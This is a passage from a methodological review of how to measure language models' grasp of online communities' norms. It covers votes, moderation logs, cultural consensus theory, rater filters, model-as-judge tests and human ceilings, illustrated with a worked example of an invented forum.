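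The measures of acceptance were upvotes and depth of discussion on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, and likes and reposts on the Russian network VK. Some of these are doubtful signs of approval, since people also reply to a post to object to it.

Gerard and Volkova checked the method on pairs of replies from seven subreddits where they knew the votes. Although it never saw the votes, the method picked the more popular reply between 57% and 72% of the time, depending on the subreddit, compared with 65% to 80% for a model trained on people's preferences. The method did better when the votes were lopsided.

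But the past replies in this check included both popular and unpopular ones, so the program measured how typical a reply was, not how a community's accepted replies differ from its rejected ones. Typical replies are often popular, but an unusually good answer could score badly because nobody had written anything like it before.

The later results also suggest that the models learned mostly from ordinary text. AI judges preferred the method's replies to an unadapted model's 72–81% of the time. That fell to 54–58% when the other model had simply been trained to imitate the community's text.

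The fact that moderators left an unpopular comment up is weak evidence that it was acceptable, at least on a large forum. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, searched 97 of the most popular subreddits for comments that broke widely shared norms, such as those against bigotry and personal attacks. They estimated that moderators removed about one in twenty of these comments in 2016–17 and one in ten in December 2020, when violations made up about 4% of all comments. At the 2020 rates, an answer key that labeled every surviving comment "acceptable" would be right about most comments but would mislabel about nine in ten violations.

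Moderators may leave up some apparent violations because the community tolerates them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some subreddits deliberately allow vulgar or sexual comments. They used classifiers to find likely violations and crowdworkers to confirm them, so their estimate depends partly on outsiders' judgments.

Gerard and Volkova themselves warn against treating acceptance as endorsement or consent. The signal leaves out silent readers, marginalized members and people who have left. If the greeting with the slur drives away the newcomers who dislike it, fewer people remain to object, and the forum will seem to accept the greeting more and more. A model trained on this behavior would also learn a community's harmful habits. In an eating-disorder forum, for example, members might reward one another for eating less.

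### What gets upvoted

Early comments have more time to collect votes, and a forum that lists popular comments first tends to increase their lead. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how votes influence later votes by giving a single upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news discussion site. These comments ended up with scores about 25% higher on average. Three hundred upvotes are therefore weaker evidence than the independent opinions of 300 people.

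Voters also reward style. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) compared advice from four language models with top-voted comments on 11,565 posts in r/relationship_advice. According to van Nuenen, voting in this subreddit favors direct, morally certain advice and hides ambivalence. Humor may help too. About 22% of the popular comments in CARE were sarcastic, but Wen and colleagues don't compare them with less popular ones.

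Van Nuenen measured how readily advice pointed toward a breakup by counting words such as "leave" and "divorce" and dividing by the combined count of those words and words such as "stay" and "communicate".

| Posts | Top comments | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,565 | 0.58 | 0.20–0.40 |
| The 153 on which at least 70% of comments used the language of leaving | 0.87 | 0.34–0.57 |

van Nuenen concludes that the models recognize harm but hold back from telling people to act, and that they do this however clear the situation is. The first part is well supported for these four models, which were inexpensive ones rather than the most advanced available. The second part is less convincing. Choosing posts because many commenters said "leave" raises the figure for the top comments by design. The models' figures rose too, by 40% to 70% of their starting values, compared with 50% for the comments.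 So they did respond to the more serious posts, but from a lower starting point.

Van Nuenen does not use the top comments as an answer key and says they are not "a normative gold standard". Grading against them would mark a model wrong for suggesting a conversation. The commenters hear one side of the story, don't know whether the person could afford to move out, and seldom learn what happened next.

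Their certainty also seems to depend on whether a story is familiar. Controlling behavior was the topic of 28% of the posts with strong agreement but only 8% of all posts, while posts about family conflict or cultural differences rarely produced agreement. In private, members might be less sure than the comments they upvote suggest. The study didn't include private responses, so we can't tell from the top comments whether most members think someone should leave or whether "leave" is just the answer that gets the most upvotes.

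### When members and moderators disagree

Moderators' decisions look like a better source for an answer key than votes, because a removal is at least a judgment that a post broke a rule. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, tested whether members agree with these judgments. Members of this subreddit post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers surveyed 798 users about 1,876 comments that someone had reported. For each comment, users said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the real moderators would do.

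Users supported the rules, with average ratings between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5. But their opinions about individual comments correlated only weakly to moderately with the moderators' decisions, from about 0.15 to 0.45 depending on the rule. Their predictions of those decisions were hardly better. One rule requires direct replies to challenge the original post. Users expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under it, but the moderators had removed 80%.

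Users' predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with their own preferences, so users may have had little else to base them on. When Koshy and colleagues showed users the rules and asked which ones applied, the users' answers matched the moderators' decisions only slightly better. A model could therefore understand both the written rules and the members' views and still score badly when tested against a log of removals.

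Users also disagreed with each other. Two who saw the same comment disagreed 30% of the time, so the moderators had no single verdict from members to match. In a pilot with four moderators and 134 comments, two moderators disagreed only 14% of the time. But the four disagreed with the team's original decisions 26% of the time, almost as often as users disagreed with those decisions on the same comments (30%). These figures are rough because the pilot was small and deliberately included several kinds of difficult case. Even so, an evaluator should probably ask moderators to judge some old cases again before using the moderation log as an answer key.

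A log can also be misleading about what the moderators thought. The subreddit lets people award a "delta" to a commenter who persuaded them to change their mind. When someone misuses a delta, the moderators usually give a warning before removing anything, so the log may show a comment staying up even though the moderators believed it broke the rule.

All these comments had been reported, so they were more contentious than most. Members and moderators would presumably agree more often about unreported comments. But they may also agree more on r/ChangeMyView than on most subreddits. Koshy and colleagues approached the moderators of 20 subreddits, and only this team, which had already tried to bring its decisions closer to members' views, agreed to share its records.

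### Editors' revisions and readers' preferences

Wikipedia has both a written norm and a public record of editors applying it. Under its Neutral Point of View policy, editors should, among other things, avoid stating opinions as facts and prefer nonjudgmental language. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether language models apply the policy as editors do. For their answer key, they took passages that editors had changed to make them more neutral, and counted every original as biased and every edited version as neutral.

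In the first test, ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4 labeled 300 of these texts, half of them biased. The models averaged 58% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the best combination of model and instructions reached about 64%. Giving the models the policy itself made no significant difference.

The models also made different mistakes. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the texts biased, while Mistral-Medium too often called them neutral. The models were often right only because a text contained an obviously loaded word. This shortcut failed on a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. The models marked it as biased, although the insult came from the advertisement, not Wikipedia.

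In the second test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased texts under four sets of instructions. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured recall, the share of the editor's word deletions that GPT-4 also made, and precision, the share of GPT-4's word deletions that the editor also made. If an editor deletes only "unfortunately" and a model deletes that word and two others, recall is 100% and precision is 33%.

GPT-4's average recall was 79% and its precision 37%. It usually found what the editor had objected to but changed a lot else, about 14 words per text compared with the editors' 4. It mostly added words, while editors mostly cut them. Telling it to change only what was necessary raised precision to 47% at best, and recall then fell to 67%.

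The researchers then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 crowdworkers in the United States without saying which came from an editor. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. In a pilot that allowed ties, participants called 21% of pairs equally neutral but still favored GPT-4's version overall.

GPT-4's rewrites look excessive when compared with Wikipedia editors' changes, but crowdworkers preferred them to the editors' own. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's many small improvements in grammar and style influenced the crowdworkers. These raters had read an introduction to neutral language and answered three practice questions, and the median participant got two right. They probably resemble Wikipedia's readers more than its editors, so their preference is good evidence of what readers like but weak evidence of what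 editors consider neutral.

The editors' changes are also an imperfect standard. One text said that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which makes the claim stronger, while one of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat". In another case, the editor deleted "noted" before a photographer's name, but one of GPT-4's versions added that he was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is no more neutral than "noted".

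Each change was also one editor's decision at one moment, and editors often argue over changes. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 142 rewrites of 39 facts over three years in the article on clean coal technology. A revision from the middle of such a dispute would be labeled "neutral" in the answer key even if another editor objected to it an hour later.

The study did not have other editors, the obvious judges, compare the two versions without knowing who wrote them. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that a panel of editors would have been ideal but difficult to recruit. Such a panel could have shown whether GPT-4's extra changes break the editors' shared norm or only differ from one editor's habits. The models are now old, and current ones may well edit more like Wikipedians, but an evaluator would still need this panel to find out.

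### Which norm each record captures

Of the four kinds of norm introduced at the beginning, these records are informative about three, each with a qualification.

| Record | Closest kind of norm | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | What members privately approve of | Covers only people who vote, and mixes approval with timing, humor and confidence |
| Replies that are typical of the community | What members do | Leaves out people who stay silent or have left |
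| Moderators' removals | What the rules say | Shows how a few people enforced the rules on the posts they noticed |
| Editors' revisions | What the rules say | Shows how one editor applied them once |

In the invented forum, 70 of 100 regulars use the greeting, 40 approve of it, and the rules ban it. A method based on typical replies would probably classify the greeting as acceptable, while one based on a consistent log of removals would classify it as unacceptable. The votes could go either way, depending on whether the 40 who approve vote more often than the 60 who don't. An evaluator could therefore get whichever answer they wanted by choosing which record to use, so they should decide which norm to measure before looking at any of the records.

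None of these records directly measures what members think other members expect, which is the remaining kind of norm. The best evidence of it in a forum's history is probably in the text rather than the counts, such as when a regular tells a newcomer "we don't do that here". But regulars have no reason to write this about a norm that everyone already follows, so the most widely followed norms may leave the least evidence. An evaluator would still have to ask members about those.

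## How can a judge's competence be measured without an answer key?

Some members of a community know its norms better than others. A newcomer to a forum may misread a greeting that a ten-year regular understands. An evaluator has no answer key to test them against, which is why the evaluator is asking them in the first place. Anthropologists have the same problem when they interview people about an unfamiliar culture. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) offered a solution called cultural consensus theory.

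Romney and colleagues start from the idea that people who know a subject tend to give the same answers, while people who don't know it guess differently. Tennis players, for example, should agree about tennis more than other people do. Romney and colleagues also describe work by the anthropologist Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. The informants who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked them again, which suggests that their agreement came from knowledge.

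### Competence from agreement

The theory makes three assumptions:

1. A single answer key applies to all the judges.
2. The judges answer independently, so they agree only through knowledge or luck.
3. Each judge is equally competent on every question.

Competence, written D, is the probability that a judge knows the shared answer. A judge who doesn't know the answer guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a judge with D = 0.8 knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so gets 90% right.

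Two judges with competences D₁ and D₂ both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they match. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time. The probability of a match is therefore

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2 = (1 + D₁D₂)/2.

If M is the share of questions on which they match, then D₁D₂ = 2M − 1. One pair of judges gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three judges form three pairs, which is:

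| Pair | Share of matches | Product of competences (2M − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 78% | 0.56 |
| A and C | 74% | 0.48 |
| B and C | 71% | 0.42 |

Without knowing any of the answers, the evaluator can multiply the first two products and divide by the third to get the square of A's competence: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. So A's competence is 0.8, B's is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and C's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

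Ten judges form 45 pairs, and their match rates won't fit the formula exactly because of chance. So Romney and colleagues use a form of factor analysis to find the competences that best fit all the pairs.

### From competence to an answer key

Once the evaluator knows the competences, the judges can vote on each question, with more weight for the better ones. For yes-or-no questions, the correct weight is

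ln[(1 + D) / (1 − D)],

the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. A's vote counts 2.20, B's 1.73 and C's 1.39. If A calls a post acceptable and the other two call it unacceptable, they outvote A by 3.12 to 2.20. The probability that they are right is about 72%, if both answers were equally likely to begin with. With a competence of 0.95, A would have a weight of 3.66 and would outvote them both.

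To check the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Competences estimated only from matches between students' answers correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers, and the weighted vote got 39 of the 40 answers right. With just four students, two of them chosen because they had done badly, the method still recovered 37.

The method can't detect a mistake that most of the judges share. The 41 students' combined answer was wrong on only one question, whether an actor called Burton had played Spartacus, because most of them mistakenly thought he had.

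### Is there only one key?

The first assumption, that there is a single answer key, can be tested. If it holds, every entry in the table of products is two competences multiplied together, so one pattern explains the whole table. Eigenvalues measure how much of the table each pattern explains. The first eigenvalue should therefore be much larger than the second, and nobody's estimated competence should be negative. Researchers usually look for a ratio of at least 3 to 1 between the first two eigenvalues. The students' ratio was about 5 to 1.

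Weller asked people in Guatemala to sort 27 diseases by whether they were contagious, and by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicine. The first pattern explained 69% of the variation for contagion, and the second explained 8%. For hot and cold, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values. These people apparently had no common view of which diseases needed which medicine, although many writers had assumed that the hot-cold distinction was a shared cultural belief in Latin America.

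Researchers now use the method on norms too. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* applied it to 392 people's responses to statements about their culture. The wording of the questions affects which norm the method recovers. Romney and colleagues intend it for shared beliefs rather than personal preferences, so it suits "Would the regulars accept this greeting?" better than "Do you like this greeting?" In the invented forum, where regulars overestimate each other's approval, the method would recover that overestimate. A regular who knew that only 40 of 100 members approve would look less competent than the others.

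### Seven outsiders and three insiders

Suppose that seven outsiders and three regulars judge 100 posts from the forum, and that each group has its own answer key. The keys agree on 75 posts and differ on the other 25, such as a post that outsiders read as an insult and regulars read as a greeting. Every judge has a competence of 0.8, measured against their own group's key.

| Pair of judges | Expected matches |
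|---|---|
| Two outsiders | 82% |
| Two insiders | 82% |
| An outsider and an insider | 66% |

Fitting a single key to these figures gives each outsider a competence of about 0.79 and each insider about 0.50. The outsiders have 21 pairs among themselves and the insiders only three, so the best fit is close to the outsiders' key. The weighted vote then favors the outsiders further, because it counts each of their votes about twice as much as an insider's. On the 25 disputed posts, the recovered answers would nearly always match the outsiders'.

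The eigenvalue test wouldn't detect this. The first eigenvalue is more than three times the second, and all the competences are positive, so the panel appears to share one culture. If the keys agreed on only 50 posts, which is no better than chance, the insiders' estimated competence would fall to zero. The ratio would then be so close to 3 to 1 that the panel could pass or fail the test.

Researchers sometimes remove judges with low competence scores. *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication* dropped eight participants whose competence was below 0.30, a common cutoff. Removing them makes sense if they were careless or misunderstood the task. In the forum example with unrelated answer keys, the same rule would remove every insider, and the remaining panel would easily pass the eigenvalue test.

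### Consensus among models

Panels of language models can also agree without knowing a community's answers. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, asked ten models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from ten countries would, using six versions of the prompt. They compared the models' consensus with that of real respondents. On perceptions of corruption, the two consensuses matched on at least 80% of questions on average. On perceptions of science and technology, they matched on fewer than half, yet the models agreed with each other more closely than the people did.

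Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a model's high competence score means its answers are close to the majority's, not that it has better cultural knowledge. Independence is also a problem, because models learn from overlapping text and six prompts to one model hardly count as six separate informants.

The problem is worse when a single model simulates the whole panel. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), one model answered moral dilemmas as four different people from each of 20 countries. All 20 panels passed the eigenvalue test, with a median ratio of 23.3 to 1. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that each panel has one coherent consensus, but that consensus could simply be the model's own view repeated four times.

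### How quality filters remove insiders

Crowdsourcing projects often score raters by how well they agree with the majority. Kumar and colleagues used a simple filter of this kind when they kept the three raters who agreed most. In the forum example, each outsider would agree with the majority on about 90% of posts and each insider on about 70%. A filter that required 80% agreement would probably remove all three insiders and nobody else.

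The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more sophisticated method in 1979, and many later ones build on it. Their model treats both the true labels and each rater's error rates as unknown, and estimates them in turns:

1. It takes a first guess at the true labels, usually from the majority.
2. It estimates how often each rater gives each label when the true label is "hateful" and when it is "acceptable".
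3. It estimates the true labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

The model records each rater's errors separately for each label, so it can account for a rater who is merely strict. But it still assumes that each post has one true label. On the disputed posts, the first estimate of that label would usually match the outsiders' answer, so the insiders would appear to make more errors and lose influence in the next round.

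A later method, MACE, assumes that a rater either gives the correct label or is "spamming", and defines the rater's competence as the probability of giving the correct label. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes how researchers use this score to rank raters and discard those who score lowest. The drawback, according to the paper's subtitle, is that "Spam Filtering Distorts Data Label Distributions."

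Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested such methods on simulated data in which 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, labeled 500 items. The two groups had different true answers on some items. Majority voting, the Dawid and Skene model, MACE and two other methods recovered the larger group's answers well, but they did worse on the smaller group's answers as the share of disputed items grew.

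### Methods that allow several keys

Ivey and colleagues propose a model that estimates a separate true label for each group while still screening for careless raters. In their simulations, it recovered most of both groups' true labels, and its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' real competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, the simulations gave each group a single answer key, exactly as the model assumes, whereas real groups also disagree internally. The method also requires knowing each rater's group and having enough raters from each group label every item. With five raters per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of items would have no minority rater.

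If the evaluator doesn't know the groups, the pattern of agreement can help reveal them. Two judges who really had a competence of 0.50 would match on only 62% of posts, because they would often be guessing. The three insiders match on 82%, so a second answer key is a better explanation than carelessness.

Anthropologists look for this kind of leftover agreement by subtracting the agreement that a single answer key predicts from the agreement they observe. *What makes partnerships work* applied this method to beliefs about why partnerships succeed. The eigenvalue ratio was 2.96, almost at the usual threshold, and the leftover agreement suggested that subgroups might differ beneath an overall consensus. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008) asked how to detect several sets of beliefs about heavy bleeding after childbirth in Matlab, Bangladesh,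 and how much each person draws on each set, since people may learn from experience, relatives and school.

Other researchers use models that allow more than one shared answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends one such model, by Anders and colleagues. It also adjusts for differences in how people use a rating scale, such as a tendency to avoid its ends. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) applies this approach to opinions about AI.

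Like the perspectivist models described earlier, these methods keep the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But they don't establish which group belongs to the community. If the forum panel produces two answer keys, the evaluator still has to find out which three people are regulars.

### When may a model replace human raters?

Agreement also decides the outcome of a popular test of whether a model can take over from human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest collecting labels from at least three people on 50 to 100 items. The procedure is as follows:

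1. Set one rater aside.
2. On each item, check whether the model's label or that rater's label matches more of the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
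5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 when the raters are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts, because experts cost more to replace. This could be backwards for norms. Insiders may be expensive because few other people know what they know, in which case an evaluator should tolerate fewer mistakes from their replacement. The researchers do say that the consequences of mistakes can affect the choice of ε.

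They also prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, the ideal model under this test is one that always gives the raters' majority answer. That makes the choice of raters decisive. By a rough calculation for the ten judges and 100 posts above, with ε at 0.1:

| Model | Raters it beats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the outsiders' answer | All ten | Passes |
| Always gives the insiders' answer | Only the three insiders | Fails |

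The model that applies the forum's norms perfectly fails, while the model that gets a quarter of the posts wrong passes. If the three insiders were the only raters, the results would be reversed.

Calderon and colleagues advise using experts where possible and warn against comparing a model with deliberately weak raters. They point out that inconsistent raters make the test harder to pass, which offers some protection against this. But outsiders who share a misunderstanding of the community's norms are consistent, so the protection doesn't apply to them.

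They also offer a version for when only one expert is available. The model passes if it matches the expert better than non-experts do. An evaluator who can recruit only one regular could use this version, with crowdworkers as the non-experts. But a model can outperform crowdworkers who know nothing about the forum and still be a poor judge of it. The result also depends entirely on one regular's opinions.

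Most crowdsourced datasets can't use the original test because different people labeled different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by drawing three human labels per item, replacing one with the model's, and measuring how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement, which is one minus alpha, may rise by at most 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.40, its disagreement is 0.60, which may rise to 0.66, so alpha may fall to 0.34. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 47% of the 201 combinations tested when each used its best prompt.

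Omar and colleagues also simulated raters from a larger and a smaller group. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They recommend testing a model within each group if it has to represent each one, which requires at least three raters per item from every group. ModelCitizens has three insiders per post, so it would just meet that minimum.

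They advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because with agreement that low, even a model that answers at random can pass. That would rule out using the test on some of Chance and colleagues' questions about reclaimed slurs.

An evaluator can also make a pass more likely by testing many models. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' answers, tried about 56 combinations of model and prompt for each of 103 grading criteria and found at least one suitable combination for 90 of the criteria. Only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed. With so many attempts, some may pass by luck, so it would be safer to retest the chosen combination on new items.

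### Checks that don't depend on agreement with the panel

To find out whether the three insiders are poor judges or just outnumbered, an evaluator needs evidence other than the panel's consensus. The evaluator could ask members whom they would trust to judge such posts, much as the Chicago team relied on a local organization to choose its experts. Members can nominate someone without knowing how that person labeled anything, so an unusual verdict doesn't count against the nominee. But they may nominate people who are popular or who belong to their own faction. Asking members who don't know each other well, and choosing people whom several of them name, should reduce this bias.

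Members can also write a knowledge test. The Chicago experts could have asked what "lacking" means or whose face appears in a drawing, and the forum's regulars could ask how a running joke began. It matters that members write the questions, because a test based on researchers' own judgments, like Goyal and colleagues' screening test, favors people who share those judgments. Questions about facts avoid this problem because their answers can be checked against old posts. On a test of 20 questions with four options each, someone who guessed every answer would get ten or more right only about 1% of the time.

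Calderon and colleagues allow an evaluator to weight raters by their results on such a test. But someone can know a forum's history without judging well what its members accept, and an outsider could study old posts to prepare for the test. Romney and colleagues note that someone who knows a lot about sailing may know little about tennis, so the questions should cover the same kind of material as the posts being rated.

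Asking a judge the same questions twice helps to distinguish carelessness from a different point of view. If the judge guesses afresh each time, the match formula also applies to their two sets of answers, which agree with probability (1 + D²)/2. An insider in the example would match 82% of their earlier answers, which implies a competence of 0.8 instead of the panel's estimate of 0.50. Judges who remember their first answers will look more competent than they are. A consistent outsider will also do well, so this test shows only that a judge is following some answer key, which may not be the community's.

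Finally, an evaluator can ask judges to predict each other's answers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) uses these predictions to avoid the assumption in cultural consensus models that the consensus is correct. Prelec and colleagues proposed a simple version, in which the evaluator chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

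Suppose all seven outsiders call the greeting hateful and expect 90% of the panel to agree. The three regulars call it acceptable but know how strangers read the word, so they expect 70% to call it hateful. On average, the panel predicts that 84% will say "hateful" and 16% "acceptable". The actual share for "acceptable" is 30%, which is more than predicted, so the method selects the regulars' answer even though they were outvoted. This works because the regulars understand the outsiders better than the outsiders understand them, as minorities often did in Collins's imitation games. If the outsiders had correctly predicted a 70–30 split, neither answer would have been more popular than expected, and the method would have given no reason to prefer the regulars.

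## What does a human ceiling set by outsiders measure?

Many benchmark papers report a human score next to the models' scores, and readers tend to treat it as the score to beat. In a test of a community's norms, the human score depends on who set the answer key, who took the test and which question they answered, so it is ambiguous even if everyone involved is an insider.

### One group, several human scores

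Suppose a test has three posts from the forum. Among all the regulars, 90% call the first post acceptable, 70% the second and 60% the third, so the majority's answer is "acceptable" each time. A regular picked at random scores 73% on average against the majority's answers, while a program that always gives the majority's answer scores 100%.

The program doesn't have better judgment than the regulars. It scores higher because the key contains only majority views, and every regular is sometimes in the minority. The evaluator could also score each answer against one randomly chosen regular at a time, which gives different figures:

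| Who answers | Scored against the majority | Scored against one regular at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A regular, giving their own verdict | 73% | 64% |
| A program that always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 73% |

An evaluator could call 64%, 73% or 100% the human ceiling and defend the choice. The program beats the typical regular in both columns.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue for the second column whenever a question has no single correct answer. A moderation tool makes one decision per post, which satisfies only the people who agree with it. Averaging a model's scores against individual raters estimates the share of people who agree, while scoring against the majority exaggerates it. On the third post, "acceptable" gets full marks under the majority key although 40% of the regulars object.

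The choice can also change which model wins. Suppose model A gives the majority's answer only on the first post, and model B gives it only on the other two. B wins 67% to 33% when the models are scored against the majority key. But A wins 53% to 47% when they are scored against one regular at a time, because nearly every regular would disagree with B's one wrong answer.

Resnick and colleagues recommend the same method where a correct answer exists but obvious mistakes do more damage than borderline ones. If a correct answer exists and all mistakes are equally bad, they find no panel size that guarantees the right score, and the evaluator needs the correct answers. A forum's written ban on slurs might fit this second case, but its unwritten norms usually don't.

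### The highest score anyone could get

If only a few people set the answer key, even a program that always predicts the whole forum's majority view will lose marks. With five regulars voting on each of the three posts, the panel would pick the minority's answer on the 60–40 post about a third of the time. The program would then score about 84%.

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, developed a way to estimate this limit, which they call BEST. They imagine an oracle that knows how the whole population divides on each item but not how the few people who labeled it happened to vote. The evaluator doesn't know the population's division either, so BEST works backwards from the votes:

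1. It estimates from the whole dataset how common lopsided and close divisions are.
2. For each item, it combines this with the votes to work out how likely each possible division is.
3. It calculates the score the oracle would get under each division, and averages.

For example, if there are two labels and every split of opinion between them is equally likely beforehand, a 5–0 vote means a 98% chance that the oracle's answer matches the panel's majority. The chance falls to 89% for a 4–1 vote and 66% for a 3–2 vote. In simulations where Lourie and colleagues knew the oracle's real score, the estimates were off by about 3% at most, even with three votes per item.

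They applied BEST to two datasets. The first has 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe something they did and commenters vote on who was in the wrong. For the second, crowdworkers chose the less ethical action in each of 10,000 pairs. The actions, such as asking a family to keep a toddler quiet in a library, come from those anecdotes. The table gives F1 scores out of 1, averaged over the possible answers so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

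| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.846 |

The models date from 2020, so the bottom two rows are more interesting. A model that scored 0.60 on the anecdotes would beat the human score but still fall well short of what is possible. Lourie and colleagues call human performance "misleadingly low" on ambiguous tasks and recommend BEST as the target instead.

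BEST depends on the raters, as any other score does. The subreddit's own commenters voted on the anecdotes, so 0.707 is a limit on how well a model can predict insiders' judgments. The 0.846 is a limit on predicting the judgments of crowdworkers whom the researchers had screened with MACE, which favors raters who agree with the majority. It doesn't measure how well a model could predict the subreddit's view of the same actions. The main text doesn't identify the people who produced the human score of 0.490. If they were strangers to the subreddit, some of the gap between 0.490 and 0.707 may come from their unfamiliarity with its habits rather than from the difficulty of speaking for a divided group.

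A second method scores models against individuals. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, published the year before the work on jury learning, ask how many people would agree with a classifier's decision once their slips have been removed. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they could judge the same item repeatedly without remembering it. If p is the chance that an answer differs from the primary label, then with two labels a person contradicts their own earlier answer with probability

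r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Gordon and colleagues estimated r from a large set of online comments in which some people had unknowingly rated the same comment twice. On comments where raters split about 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so p is about 0.18. They then took an oracle that always gives the majority's answer, like the program in the forum example, and scored it against individual labels corrected for these slips.

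| Task | Oracle's accuracy against individuals |
|---|---|
| Choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence | 99.7% |
| Naming the object in a small photograph | 91.1% |
| Rating web pages for adult content | 79.5% |
| Judging whether an article is credible | 62.6% |

On an ordinary majority key, the oracle would score 100% on all four. For toxicity they measured how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect. A real classifier scored 0.973 on the majority key but 0.726 against individuals, and the oracle managed only 0.734. So the classifier had almost caught up with the oracle, and most of what looked like room for improvement was disagreement between people. (The 0.734 isn't quite a maximum, because the oracle answers only yes or no. A model that ranked comments by how many people object to them could do better.)

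The correction for slips is rougher than the general point. When Gordon and colleagues tested it on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, it moved the accuracy figure only 27% of the way toward the correct value. They also warn that annotators may not represent the people a model will affect. They add that this can distort their measure more than it distorts scoring against a majority key, because merging labels hides some of the differences.

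### "Superhuman" at norms

GPT-4.5 outperformed all the participants tested by Strimling and colleagues, but only the model was predicting the group's ratings, as in the first column of the forum example. A model that ranks high on such a test can still make mistakes that few people would make. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.0 out of 9 for waving to a friend in one's own room, but the participants' average was 7.7.

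"Superhuman" can also mean that a model is closer to the truth than people are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a way to establish this without knowing the truth. If two annotators are each right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, they will agree at least p² of the time. The square root of their agreement rate is therefore an upper limit on their average accuracy. The rate at which the model matches the annotators' majority serves as a lower limit on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower limit exceeds the people's upper limit, and there are enough items to rule out luck, the model counts as superhuman. By this test, several models for judging sentiment and logical inference were already superhuman.

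The lower limit also assumes that, on items the majority gets wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the majority's mistake. Without this assumption the test can fail, as it would with the seven outsiders in the earlier forum panel. They agree on 82% of posts but share a misreading of 25%. A model that has learned to answer exactly as outsiders do would match their majority on more than 99% of posts, while the outsiders' upper limit is √0.82, or 91%. Given a few thousand posts of this kind, the model would pass the test as superhuman, with an estimated accuracy above 99%.

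Against the regulars' answer key, the model scores 75%, the average outsider 70%, and an ordinary regular 90%. The model therefore outperforms the outsiders who labeled the data, which is all Xu and colleagues mean by "outperform."

### When outsiders set the key

In ModelCitizens, insiders and outsiders gave the same label to 72.5% of posts. A model that predicted the insiders' label perfectly would therefore score 72.5% when graded against the outsiders' labels. If other outsiders scored 85% and the benchmark used that as its human ceiling, the model would appear worse than people at understanding the group.

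An evaluator who has only the outsiders' key can still work out how well a model might do with insiders. Let r now be the share of posts on which the two keys agree, a the model's accuracy on the outsiders' key, and b its accuracy on the insiders' key. Let x be the share of all posts on which the keys agree and the model matches them. The model then sides with the outsiders on a − x of the posts in dispute. A share 1 − r is in dispute, and with only two labels, the model must side with the insiders on the rest of those. So

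b = x + (1 − r) − (a − x) = 2x + 1 − r − a.

The share x can't be larger than a or r. It also can't be smaller than 0 or a + r − 1, because the model can't match the outsiders on more disputed posts than there are. Putting these limits into the equation gives

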